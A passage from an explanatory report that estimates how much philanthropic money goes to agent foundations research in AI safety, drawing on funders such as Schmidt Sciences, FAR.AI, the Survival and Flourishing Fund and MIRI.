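Schmidt Sciences has no heading for agent foundations in its 2026 agenda either, although some of its questions are close to the field. It wants to know when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what a model will do, how models represent beliefs and goals, and when separate agents learn to collude. It also accepts proposals that don't match its list. It prefers testable theory. For example, it notes that most work on how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves has been theoretical,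 and wants to encourage experiments now that models are good enough for them.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The commitments would be enough to pay 200 theorists $150,000 each for a year. FAR.AI plans to use the money to expand research on the safety of frontier models.

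The Survival and Flourishing Fund also still supports MIRI, but no longer for theory. MIRI's main aim is now to warn people about superintelligence. MIRI (2025) announced that the fund would match the first $1.6 million of donations to its fundraiser, which brought in about $3.4 million in all, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Anyone who adds up grants by recipient could easily mistake this money for agent foundations funding.

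### How much goes to agent foundations?

None of these funders publishes a spending figure for agent foundations, so an estimate has to start from the number of researchers. At $150,000 each, eight people in dedicated groups would cost $1.2 million a year, and 30 theorists would cost $4.5 million. That is about 1% to 4% of the $110 million to $130 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

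The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, because universities pay some theorists and others work without a grant for months at a time, as Demski did. The comparison is also rough, because the philanthropic total covers policy and advocacy as well as technical research, and it comes from a year before the headcount.

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Even the lowest of those figures is more than 30 theorists would cost today. Only part of that money went to agent foundations, so the field's funding has fallen by less than this comparison suggests.

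Other theoretical research almost certainly receives more money than agent foundations. The Alignment Project's 60 grants average at most £450,000, and less if some of the £27 million is for later rounds. If a third of the projects were mainly theoretical, they would receive up to £9 million. That would be well above the highest estimate of annual funding for agent foundations, although the grants may last longer than a year. The institute's announcement doesn't divide the money by field, and the boundaries between fields are unclear. A project on learning theory would count as agent foundations if it proved something about agents in general, but not if its results applied only to one way of training a network.
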